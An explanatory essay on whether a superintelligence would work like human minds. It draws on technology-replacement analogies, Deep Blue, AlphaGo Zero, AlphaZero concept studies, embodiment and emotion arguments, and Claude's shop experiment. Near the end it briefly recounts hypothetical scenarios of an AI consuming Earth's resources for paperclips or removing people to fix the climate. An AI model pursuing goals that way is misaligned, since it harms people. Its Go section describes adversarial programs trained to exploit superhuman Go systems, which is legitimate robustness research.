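The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we considered every possible long-run frequency *p* equally likely. After we see them, each value of *p* gets a weight proportional to p^k(1 − p)^(n−k), and the average of *p* with those weights is Laplace's fraction. The result is the same as adding one extra case of each kind to the count, so three out of three doesn't give a probability of 1.

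Four of the ten newer technologies differ from their predecessors in outward form, six differ in mechanism, and two differ in principle. If we treat superintelligence as the eleventh case, we get these results:

| Level | Different in the ten cases | Laplace's estimate that the next will differ |
|---|---|---|
| Outward form | 4 | 5/12, or 42% |
| Mechanism | 6 | 7/12, or 58% |
| Principle | 2 | 3/12, or 25% |

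Based on the same ten cases, a difference in mechanism is more likely than not, and a difference in principle is unlikely. The argument is about mechanism, so the relevant figure is 58%. But its best-known slogans, about cars without legs and aeroplanes that don't flap, are persuasive in large part because the machines look so different from animals.

None of these figures is a serious forecast. Laplace's rule treats the cases as independent random draws from one class, but the two car rows come from a single invention, and nobody chose the cases at random. The choice of cases also changes the answer as much as the choice of level does. The rule puts the chance of a different mechanism at 6/7, or 86%, if we count only the five supporting cases, and at 2/7, or 29%, if we count only the five awkward ones.

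### Inventions have ancestors

In *The Evolution of Technology*, the historian George Basalla (1989) argued that new technologies descend from old ones. He challenged the popular idea that a few heroic inventors produce machines that owe little to the past. In the chapter *Continuity and Discontinuity*, he notes that historians of technology reject that idea as simplistic. Dix (2012), in a blog post titled *books*, summarizes Basalla's view that people make small variations on existing things, for reasons that include playfulness, and that the less useful variants drop out. Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, asks whether theories like this are truly evolutionary, since designers, unlike natural selection, have purposes. For our question, it matters only that designers start from something that already exists.

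Basalla's thesis that every invention is a small variation on something older does not necessarily undermine the argument from replaced technologies. It gives us a reason to expect a machine to resemble its ancestors, but a technology's ancestor is often not the thing it replaced. The car's ancestors include the carriage, the bicycle and the stationary gas engine, but not the horse. The telephone grew out of the telegraph rather than out of messengers. A machine that resembles its ancestors may therefore be very unlike the animal or person whose work it takes over.

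A superintelligence would presumably descend from earlier computer systems, which suggests that it could be quite unlike a person. Yet some of those systems borrowed from people, since researchers loosely modelled artificial neural networks on the brain, and language models learn from human writing. In that respect a language model is more like Gutenberg's type, which imitated handwriting, than a car's engine, which did not imitate a horse.

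Resemblance that comes from ancestry can also fade. Cars lost their carriage bodies within a few decades, and later ironworkers gave up dovetails for bolts and rivets. If AI follows the same course, the first superintelligence might resemble us more than its successors do.

### Which cases people remember

The examples that come to mind most easily may not be typical. Technology and Society's *Things and Theories* (2025) quotes the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, who called novelty "dramatic, relatively visible and accessible to study". A replacement that looks and works like its predecessor has none of these qualities. Recombinant insulin, for example, came as a small bottle of clear liquid, just like the pig insulin it replaced, and people don't use it to illustrate how technology transforms the world.

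A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 40 out of every 100 replacements used a different mechanism, and that writers remember half of those, because they are striking, but only one in twenty of the other 60. They would then remember 20 cases of difference and 3 of similarity. A different mechanism would appear in 87% of the famous examples, more than twice the true rate of 40%.

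According to a review in American Scientist, the historian David Edgerton objects to histories of technology that focus on when things were invented rather than on what people used. He stresses that nearly every technology has alternatives, which persist and combine for decades. A history of "firsts" makes it look as if new technologies replaced old ones more cleanly than they did.

A list of replacements also leaves out the jobs that no machine has taken over. Blind people still use guide dogs, and farmers still rely on bees to pollinate many crops, perhaps because nobody has found a different mechanism that does these jobs well enough. Human mental work as a whole also belongs in this group until someone builds a superintelligence, and a list of successes can't show how hard it will be to build a machine that can do all of it.

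People can use the history of flight to argue opposite points. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to the engine that made powered flight possible, and reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Improving an aeroplane will never get it to the Moon, because that takes a rocket, which works on different principles. He adds that, in the case of intelligence, we don't know how strong the gravity we have to escape is. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would double, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put anyone into orbit.

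Brooks wrote this 117 years after the Wrights' first flight, before the language models now in use. Whether he was right about the distance to human-level AI depends on evidence about AI. He says that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy that worked. Few people who compare AI with aeroplanes admit to this, but others have probably done it too.

### What makes a past case relevant

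Fame and numbers don't make a past case good evidence, and neither does sharing many features with the present case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Peter Achinstein. "Is the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is the same length as", said of lines. For instance, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that lines of the same length do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans gather.

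Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, argued in 1966 that a good analogy needs a causal link. The shared features must tend to produce the feature being inferred, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that link. She also required observable similarities, a condition the encyclopedia describes as too strict. Physicists, for example, developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. Fluids are conserved, meaning that the total amount stays the same, and this is central to how they behave. When physicists found that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable on Hesse's view.

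The simple comparison between AI and aeroplanes fails Hesse's test because it doesn't include a cause. The fuller version explains the pattern by the conditions engineers work under, and it comes closer to passing because most of those conditions apply to AI to some degree. But training on human writing might make AI resemble human intelligence despite those conditions, so the fuller version passes only if the effects of that training are shallow.

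In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed a test for arguments by analogy that starts from the reasons behind the known case. That case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature we want to infer, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, and we might ask whether to expect the cube to have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha's method is to list everything the proof about rectangles relies on and check whether any of it is known to fail in three dimensions.

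Some of the ten replacements resembled what they replaced because they had to fit something that stayed the same. Recombinant insulin has to fit receptors in the human body, which haven't changed. Gutenberg's books had to suit customers who had learned to read from handwritten pages, and the first cars had to seat people of the same size and shape as carriage passengers. The Iron Bridge resembled older bridges because its builders used the methods they knew. Neither reason led to an engine that works like muscle, since a vehicle rolls equally well whatever pulls it.

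If those are the causes, the history of technology supports a mixed forecast for AI. A superintelligence that worked with people would have to fit in with us, so it might resemble us somewhat, mostly in style. Brooks similarly predicts that people won't adopt AI systems that are too foreign for them to understand or empathize with. Where only the result counts, as in proving a theorem, a system wouldn't have to fit in with people, so developers would have less reason to keep a human-like mechanism. They might still keep one because they started with it, as the bridge builders kept their dovetails.

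The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general test can identify good analogies, because he thinks each one rests on particular facts. Galileo, for instance, saw points of light on the moon just beyond the edge of the sunlit part and concluded that they were mountain tops catching the sun. His inference worked because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on Earth. Bartha (2020), who had proposed tests of his own, agrees that analogical reasoning has no universal formula. If Norton is right, aeroplanes are evidence about AI only if some fact applies to both flying and thinking. We would learn more by investigating that fact than by collecting further examples like the aeroplane.

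### What defenders of the argument can keep

The weak conclusion, that a superintelligence could be unlike us, survives all these objections because it doesn't require that replacements *usually* differ from what they replace. A single engine that pulls a carriage without muscles proves that a job can be done without its familiar mechanism, however many cases like indigo there are. Brooks doubts the comparison with flight but accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence may not need to work much like a human. Only a claim about minds in particular, such as that they need a body, could defeat the weak conclusion.

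A modest conclusion needs less evidence than a bold one. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed ways other planets resemble the Earth, such as orbiting the sun, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living things on them. Susan Stebbing found his argument suggestive because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it because we knew so little about what life on a planet depends on. Both reactions make sense for AI. The history of technology is a good reason to take seriously the possibility of a superintelligence unlike human intelligence, but a much weaker reason to be confident that we will get one.

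Defenders of the strong conclusion, that a superintelligence will probably be unlike us, can fairly reply that most of the awkward cases fall outside their premise, which is about jobs that a technology took over from an animal or a person. Carriages, bridges and plant dyes are neither animals nor people. Only four of the ten rows clearly qualify: the horse, the messenger, the rower and the scribe. The mechanism changed in all four, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 5/6, or 83%, that it will change in the next case. Defenders have a principled reason for leaving out the other cases, because the causes they rely on, such as freedom from having to grow or to keep an inherited body plan, apply when engineers take over from living things.

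Four hand-picked cases are very few, and a critic could fairly add a fifth. Injected insulin does the work of the pancreas with the same molecule, which would lower the estimate to 5/7, or 71%. The principle changed in only two of the original four cases, so they give much less support for a superintelligence that differs from us in principle as well. Most of the jobs in the table were also physical. The scribe's work was the closest to mental work, and its mechanism changed completely while the page the reader saw stayed almost the same.

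## What the history of artificial intelligence adds

Most of the replacements considered so far took over physical jobs. AI researchers have been trying to mechanize mental work since the 1950s, so their record is more relevant to superintelligence than the history of flight or lighting. Some of their biggest successes came from giving up human methods, while others came from imitating brains or learning from human writing.

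### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue searched through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on, to a limited depth. It scored the resulting positions with a formula, using factors such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king. The program then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would always choose its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

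A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking *d* turns ahead means examining about 35^d positions. According to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on computer chips, Deep Blue had 16 chess chips in each of 30 linked computers and examined 200 million positions a second on average. At that rate, it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, a normal allowance for one move, but looking seven turns ahead would require about 64 billion.

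Deep Blue used alpha-beta search to reduce the number of positions it had to examine. Once it found a reply that made a move worse than one it had already considered, it skipped the other replies to that move. At best, this cuts the number of positions to about 2 × 35^(d/2) when *d* is even. Looking twelve turns ahead then requires fewer than 4 billion positions, which Deep Blue could examine well within the three minutes.

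Kasparov couldn't have played this way. Even a grandmaster examines only a few positions a second and relies on experience to pick out the moves worth considering. But Deep Blue also relied partly on standards that human players had worked out for judging positions. According to their slides, its designers aimed, among other things, to build in every such criterion that chess books contained. So the contrast with Kasparov in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* holds for Deep Blue's search, but less well for its judgement.

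### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, sees Deep Blue's victory as part of a pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that general methods that can use ever more computation, namely search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject.

He attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halved every two years, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much computation after twenty years. During a single project the amount hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a longer period, programs that can use the extra computation overtake those that can't. Built-in knowledge can hold a program back because it tends to make the program more complicated and harder to scale up.

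Sutton finds the same pattern outside games. In the 1970s DARPA, a US military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, then replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for. He recalls that many chess researchers were dismayed by Deep Blue's win and complained that people didn't play chess that way.

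This gives the argument from replaced technologies a cause specific to AI. Brains can't grow a thousand times larger in twenty years, so a method that suits a brain may be a poor choice for a machine that can use a thousand times more computation. However, Sutton chose his examples to make a point, and Deep Blue's use of chess books shows that at least one is less clear-cut than he suggests.

His lesson is also about what researchers should build into a system, which doesn't settle what the system will be like after it has learned. He wants machines "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Such a machine would resemble us in its ability to learn, and it might acquire human-like ideas from its experience or training data.

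### Go with and without human games

The London company DeepMind trained versions of its Go program with and without examples of human play. The earlier version, AlphaGo, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), AlphaGo learned to imitate moves from 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Move 37 of the second game, played by AlphaGo, surprised both Lee and the commentators, so learning from human games had not confined the program to moves that people expected.

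Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with the rules and random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it taught itself. In each position, its network gives every move a probability *p* and predicts the result as a number *v*. A search then uses these figures to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Because the search looks ahead, it usually produces better move probabilities, π, and the program uses those to choose its move. After the game, the training procedure records the result *z* as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss and adjusts the network to reduce

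(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty that discourages large adjustable numbers. The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting who will win, and the second as its suggestions come closer to the search's. The better network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it played that version under the conditions of the Lee match and won 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialized AI chips while its opponent used 48.

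The score exaggerates the benefit of learning without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues tested the changes separately and found that a newer type of network added over 600 points to AlphaGo's Elo rating, and combining its two networks into one added about 600 more. Elo measures playing strength, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it had the new design but also learned from human games and used human-designed features. After 40 days of training, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11.

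| Program | Learned from human games | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 AI chips | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 AI chips | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 4 AI chips | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero, the strongest program, trained without human games and was rated 1,446 points higher than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which still used human games, was already 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee, so most of the improvement came from changes other than removing human games.

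Silver and colleagues also trained another network of the same design solely to predict the moves of human Go experts. This more human-like network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one but played worse. The self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of its own training.

AlphaGo Zero discovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, as beginners do. Later it found standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to favor variations nobody had known. It learned ladders late, though these long capturing sequences are among the first things human players learn.

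### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the same approach to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. AlphaZero thus relied more on judging positions and less on searching large numbers of them. In this respect it was more like Kasparov than Deep Blue was, although its designers hadn't given it any human games to imitate.

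To find out whether AlphaZero's judgement also used human ideas, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tried to read chess concepts from its network, such as whether a player still had both bishops. For each concept, they trained a simple formula to predict it from the network's internal activity on up to 100,000 positions, then tested the formula on new ones. Many concepts became much easier to predict after about 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps.

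The resemblance didn't always last as AlphaZero grew stronger. Its activity matched Stockfish's hand-written measure of threats increasingly closely at first, then less closely. AlphaZero may have moved beyond that human concept or begun to represent it in a way the simple formula couldn't detect. Even when a formula does detect a concept, that shows only that the information is present, not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves. We can't tell from chess alone whether capable minds in general converge on the same concepts.

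### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero has ideas that human players lack, people might still be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such ideas without deciding beforehand what they would be. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger throughout the preferred line. In mathematical terms, they sought the simplest list of numbers **v** for which

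**v** · **z**⁺ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻

at each step, where **z**⁺ is the network's activity in the preferred line and **z**⁻ its activity in a worse one. "Simplest" means that the sizes of the numbers in **v** add up to as little as possible. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers kept a pattern only if it seemed both teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the pattern and checked whether it then chose the finished program's moves in other such positions. To test whether it was new, they checked whether activity from AlphaZero's own games accounted for the pattern better than activity from human games did. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2%.

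Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted a set of puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal explanation or told them which puzzles belonged together. Overall, they solved 25% of the first puzzles and 47% of the new ones. Three grandmasters' scores out of 12 rose from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5, while the fourth's rose from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. As a group, they improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and did worse on 2.

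In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it further, to attack a square near Black's king, and planned to retreat it to the central square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to trade a queen for a knight and a bishop, conventionally 9 points for 6. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination went against the principles they normally follow. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position and that AlphaZero is freer to use them elsewhere.

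The experiment was small, and it had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept. Still, it suggests that the best human players can learn ideas that are foreign to them once they see examples. It doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the researchers selected the ideas that another player could pick up.

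### How superhuman Go programs lose

Programs that play Go far better than any human also have weaknesses that people don't share. Researchers trained attacking programs solely to beat a superhuman Go program, and the attackers won most of their games against it, even though human amateurs could beat them. In one strategy, the attacker slowly surrounded a large ring of its opponent's stones, and the superhuman program didn't recognize the danger until it was too late. A human player learned this strategy and used it to win without a computer's help during the games.

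Later researchers tried to remove the weakness by training Go programs against known attacks and by using a different type of network. These defences helped against attacks the programs had already faced, but newly trained attackers could still beat them. Self-play had made the programs extremely strong in common positions without giving them a human player's grasp of some rare ones. Hayes and Ford expected this kind of unevenness from machines that don't imitate people. It also means that a machine's victories over every human expert in normal play are a poor basis for predicting where it will fail.

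### What AI took from brains and human writing

The networks inside these programs descend from attempts to describe the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a simplified nerve cell that fires when enough of its inputs are active. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built a machine that learned by changing the strength of the connections between such cells. An artificial neuron today still multiplies each input *x* by an adjustable strength *w* and adds up the results:

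y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here *b* is another adjustable number, and *f* is a simple function that keeps the output from being just a weighted sum.

Even one of Sutton's examples was partly inspired by biology. He credits modern computer vision to networks that use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese computer scientist, built an early network of this kind around 1980, using discoveries about the visual parts of cats' brains. Reinforcement learning also draws a good deal on psychologists' studies of how animals learn from rewards.

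These borrowings are loose. Real neurons send pulses and have an elaborate chemistry that the formula leaves out. Developers usually train networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, and neuroscientists doubt that brains do this in the same form. AI researchers used the brain much as the Wrights used birds, taking a few ideas and developing them in their own way. Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think", which is different from borrowing a way of learning.

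Learning from human writing is a much closer form of imitation, and the most general systems so far depend on it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) acknowledge that programs that learned from their own experience mastered games from backgammon to StarCraft but didn't progress to open-ended problems. Language models achieved much greater breadth by training on text about almost everything people do, which makes them the clearest case of AI advancing by imitating people. Since a superintelligence would need at least that breadth, their success is better evidence about how developers might build one than a victory at Go is.

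### A forecast that human data will matter less

Silver and Sutton expect this dependence on human data to fade. They argue that developers are running out of text good enough to improve a strong system, and that existing text can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They predict that AI will learn mostly from the results of its own actions, over months or years rather than in short conversations. They expect the amount of data from this experience to eventually far exceed the amount of human data.

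Silver and Sutton also want to change what earns a reward. If an expert scores a plan before anyone has tried it, a system can't learn that a plan the expert dislikes would have worked. They would instead reward measured results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material. They think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and expect systems to find better ones. Training on human reasoning could also preserve our mistakes. They suggest that a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits.

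Both have spent their careers on reinforcement learning, and Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, now has a commercial interest in the forecast. *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal website, says he has left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of about a billion dollars.

So far the forecast is only partly right. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, reinforcement learning is behind the newer "reasoning" language models, which work through a problem before answering. But in 2026 the leading general-purpose systems still typically begin with pretraining on human text, and reinforcement learning builds on what they learned from it. Developers reveal too little about their training for outsiders to measure how much each stage contributes.

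Silver and Sutton's own examples also began with human material. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, but that model had already learned from a vast amount of human text.

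AlphaGo's developers dropped human games within two years, which shows how quickly a system can stop needing human examples. This was easier in Go because the rules are exact and every finished game has a winner. Outside games, a measure of success may miss part of what people want, as when a student passes a Spanish exam but can't hold a conversation. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward, so people would still influence what the system learns. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, including its experience with people.

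DeepSeek's work shows how developers may limit a model's departure from human habits. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model became much better at mathematics, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

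## The view that a body, feelings or consciousness are required

Chess and Go programs do one kind of mental work, and they do it without working much like a human mind. A superintelligence would have to do almost every kind, and some philosophers and scientists believe this requires something those programs lack, such as a body, emotions, common sense rooted in human life, or consciousness. If they are right about any of these, a superintelligence would have to resemble humans in at least that respect.

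Most of the evidence for this view comes from studying people. It can show that people rely on a body, feelings or consciousness when they think, but it isn't enough to show that nothing could think without them. Similarly, a plucked bird can't fly, but flight doesn't require feathers, because bats fly without them.

### A body and skilled coping

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s onwards, thought that the hard part of everyday intelligence was knowing what is relevant. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, hoped to give computers common sense by storing a few million facts in them. Dreyfus objected in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007) that the computer would still have to find the few that mattered in a given situation. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse might be allergic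 to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, but an experienced bettor who heard one would see that it could decide the race.

Minsky's solution was to describe typical situations, such as a birthday party, and list what normally matters in each. Dreyfus replied that the computer would then need another description to recognize which situation it was in, and so on without end. One version of this difficulty, called the frame problem, is working out which facts a change in the world affects and which it doesn't.

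Dreyfus argued that people's skills prevent the frame problem from arising. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher notices the windows and ignores the chalk dust. Long experience of rooms has changed what stands out to her, so she doesn't have to look up "windows" in a mental list. What stands out also depends on her needs, her size and the way she moves. Dreyfus concluded that a computer could learn to act intelligently in our world only if it contained a detailed model of a body like ours, with our desires, pleasures and pains, and he thought nobody would ever build such a model.

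He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, had already applied a similar argument to neural networks in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). A network has to generalize from examples, but the examples alone don't determine how. After 1, 2, 4, most people would continue with 8, because each number is double the last. But 7 also fits, if the steps between the numbers grow by one each time. People mostly share a sense of which continuation is reasonable. They argued that a network learning from its own experience would share that sense only if it had our needs and emotions and a humanlike body that could get hurt.

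Language models are a direct test of whether intelligence requires a body. They run on physical computers, but *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) calls them disembodied because they don't perceive and act through a single body in a lasting world shared with others. In early 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested several models in five-minute rounds of Turing's imitation game. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

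Both results were more than a year old by October 2026, but one success is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. A system without a body can hold a conversation, which requires picking out what is relevant from one sentence to the next, and it can generalize in ways that people find reasonable.

Dreyfus's supporters could answer that the models got their sense of relevance from the writing of millions of people who had bodies. That may well be true, but it would mean that a system needs only a good record left by creatures with bodies, not a body of its own.

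### What robots find hard

The case for a body is stronger when the work is physical. Rodney Brooks became known in the 1980s for insect-like robots that had no internal map of their surroundings. They continually checked their sensors instead, so they had no stored description that could go out of date. Dreyfus considered this an important advance, but pointed out that the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their environment and never had to learn that something new mattered.

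Brooks's group then worked on a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to develop speech and coordinate its eyes and hands. Dreyfus reports that the project achieved none of its goals and the robot ended up in a museum. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, a member of the project, told Dreyfus that it had been making slow progress on all the goals, and blamed a lack of graduate students.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation for such disappointments. Our ancestors evolved the ability to perceive and move over about a billion years, and abstract reasoning is a thin and recent addition. We are so good at the older skills that we don't notice how difficult they are. This is why computers could play checkers at an adult level long before robots could get around as well as a one-year-old.

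Touch is a good example. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a volunteer picks up a match and strikes it in a few seconds, then takes several times as long after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, even though she can still see the match. According to Robohub, a foetus starts to become sensitive to touch at around eight weeks, long before it can reliably see or hear, whereas robots have mostly relied on cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and avoided contact.

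In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks predicted that current humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well, despite the hundreds of millions and perhaps billions of dollars that investors were spending to train them. Edwards (2025), in *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is 'pure fantasy'*, describes this as a prediction about current methods and useful timescales, so it doesn't rule out that a machine could someday learn to do so.

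Physical skills differ in how much they depend on touch. Cameras and lidar suit driving because a good driver avoids contact with other objects. Mitchell opened her paper with the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020 and failed to deliver, but by April 2025 the American company Waymo was selling more than 250,000 driverless rides a week.

If a superintelligence must outperform people at virtually all activities, as Genewein and colleagues require, it will need to control some kind of body, and it may have to learn from touch. Bostrom's definition mentions only cognitive performance, so a system that out-thought everybody but couldn't handle objects might still qualify. Neither definition requires a human body. Brooks expects there to be plenty of humanoid robots in fifteen years, but he thinks they won't look like today's models or like people.

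### Emotion as a guide to decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people reason badly without emotion. His best-known patient, whom he called Elliot, had lost tissue at the front of his brain to a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did very well on intelligence tests, and he could list the options in a social dilemma and predict the consequences of each. But in his own life he repeatedly made ruinous decisions, and he lost his job, his savings and two marriages. He described all this calmly and seemed to feel very little about it.

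Another patient with similar damage had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. He spent almost half an hour going through the weather, his other engagements and anything else that might be relevant. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient said that was fine. Damasio's theory was that bodily feelings normally mark some options as good or bad before we start to reason, so we have fewer to think about.

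His colleague Antoine Bechara tested the idea with a card game. Players draw from four decks. Cards from two of the decks pay $100 each but bring fines that total $1,250 for every ten cards, and cards from the other two pay $50 with fines of $250. The player's average result per card is therefore

(10 × 100 − 1,250) ÷ 10 = −$25 for the tempting decks, and

(10 × 50 − 250) ÷ 10 = +$25 for the dull ones.

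Healthy players gradually switched to the dull decks. They also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a tempting deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients didn't sweat in advance and kept choosing the tempting decks.

Later experiments weakened this evidence that decisions depend on feelings. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned healthy players more closely and found that most of those who chose well already knew which decks were better. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the tempting decks start with a run of wins. When they reordered the cards so that the fines came early, patients with this kind of damage played as well as healthy people, so the patients may have struggled with the original order because they had trouble giving up a good first impression.

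A very simple program can play this game. It keeps an estimate *V* for each deck and updates it after every card:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here *r* is what the card won or lost, and α is a small number that sets how fast the estimate changes. If the program samples every deck often enough, the estimates hover around −25 and +25, and it can choose the decks with higher estimates. AlphaGo Zero uses its estimate of who is winning in a similar way, so it doesn't have to play every line to the end.

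In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed a patient like Damasio's in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He speculated that emotions give people something like such an estimate, and a more robust one than AI systems had. If he is right, an agent that acts over long periods will need something that serves the same function as emotion. But Damasio's patients give us no reason to think that the estimate has to feel like anything, or that it has to come from a racing heart.

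### Common sense and human values

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks it is a fallacy to treat intelligence as separable from the rest of human life. She criticizes thought experiments such as Bostrom's, in which a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, and one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a climate control system decides to restore the atmosphere by getting rid of people. She finds it odd to suppose that a machine could be so brilliant and still lack basic common sense.

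Her premise is that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. She cites research suggesting that the brain systems for thought are richly linked to those for sensing and moving, and that we understand many abstract ideas through bodily metaphors. Mitchell concludes that it is "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated". This modest claim is reasonable about people, but parts that depend on one another in one design can be separate in another. Birds use their wings for both lift and thrust, for example, while aeroplanes use wings for lift and engines for thrust.

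Common sense could mean just knowing what people want, or wanting it too. A con artist understands his victim's hopes very well without sharing them. Bostrom's paperclip maker needs only the knowledge, so to rule it out, Mitchell would have to show that a mind can't know what people want without wanting it too.

Machines have acquired a good deal of common-sense knowledge. In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed testing common sense with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and asking what is too big. By 2019, language models were getting more than 90% of these right. Mitchell warns that a model can do well on such tests by exploiting statistical shortcuts, and the test's designers came to share her doubts about what it measured.

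Running a business is harder to fake. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude manage a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. At one point it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A person who knew far less wouldn't have made that mistake, and Mitchell's argument would lead us to expect roughly this kind of failure. But when Anthropic repeated the experiment later that year with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, even though the new models had no body or childhood either. Ordinary engineering could therefore reduce at least part of the unreliability.

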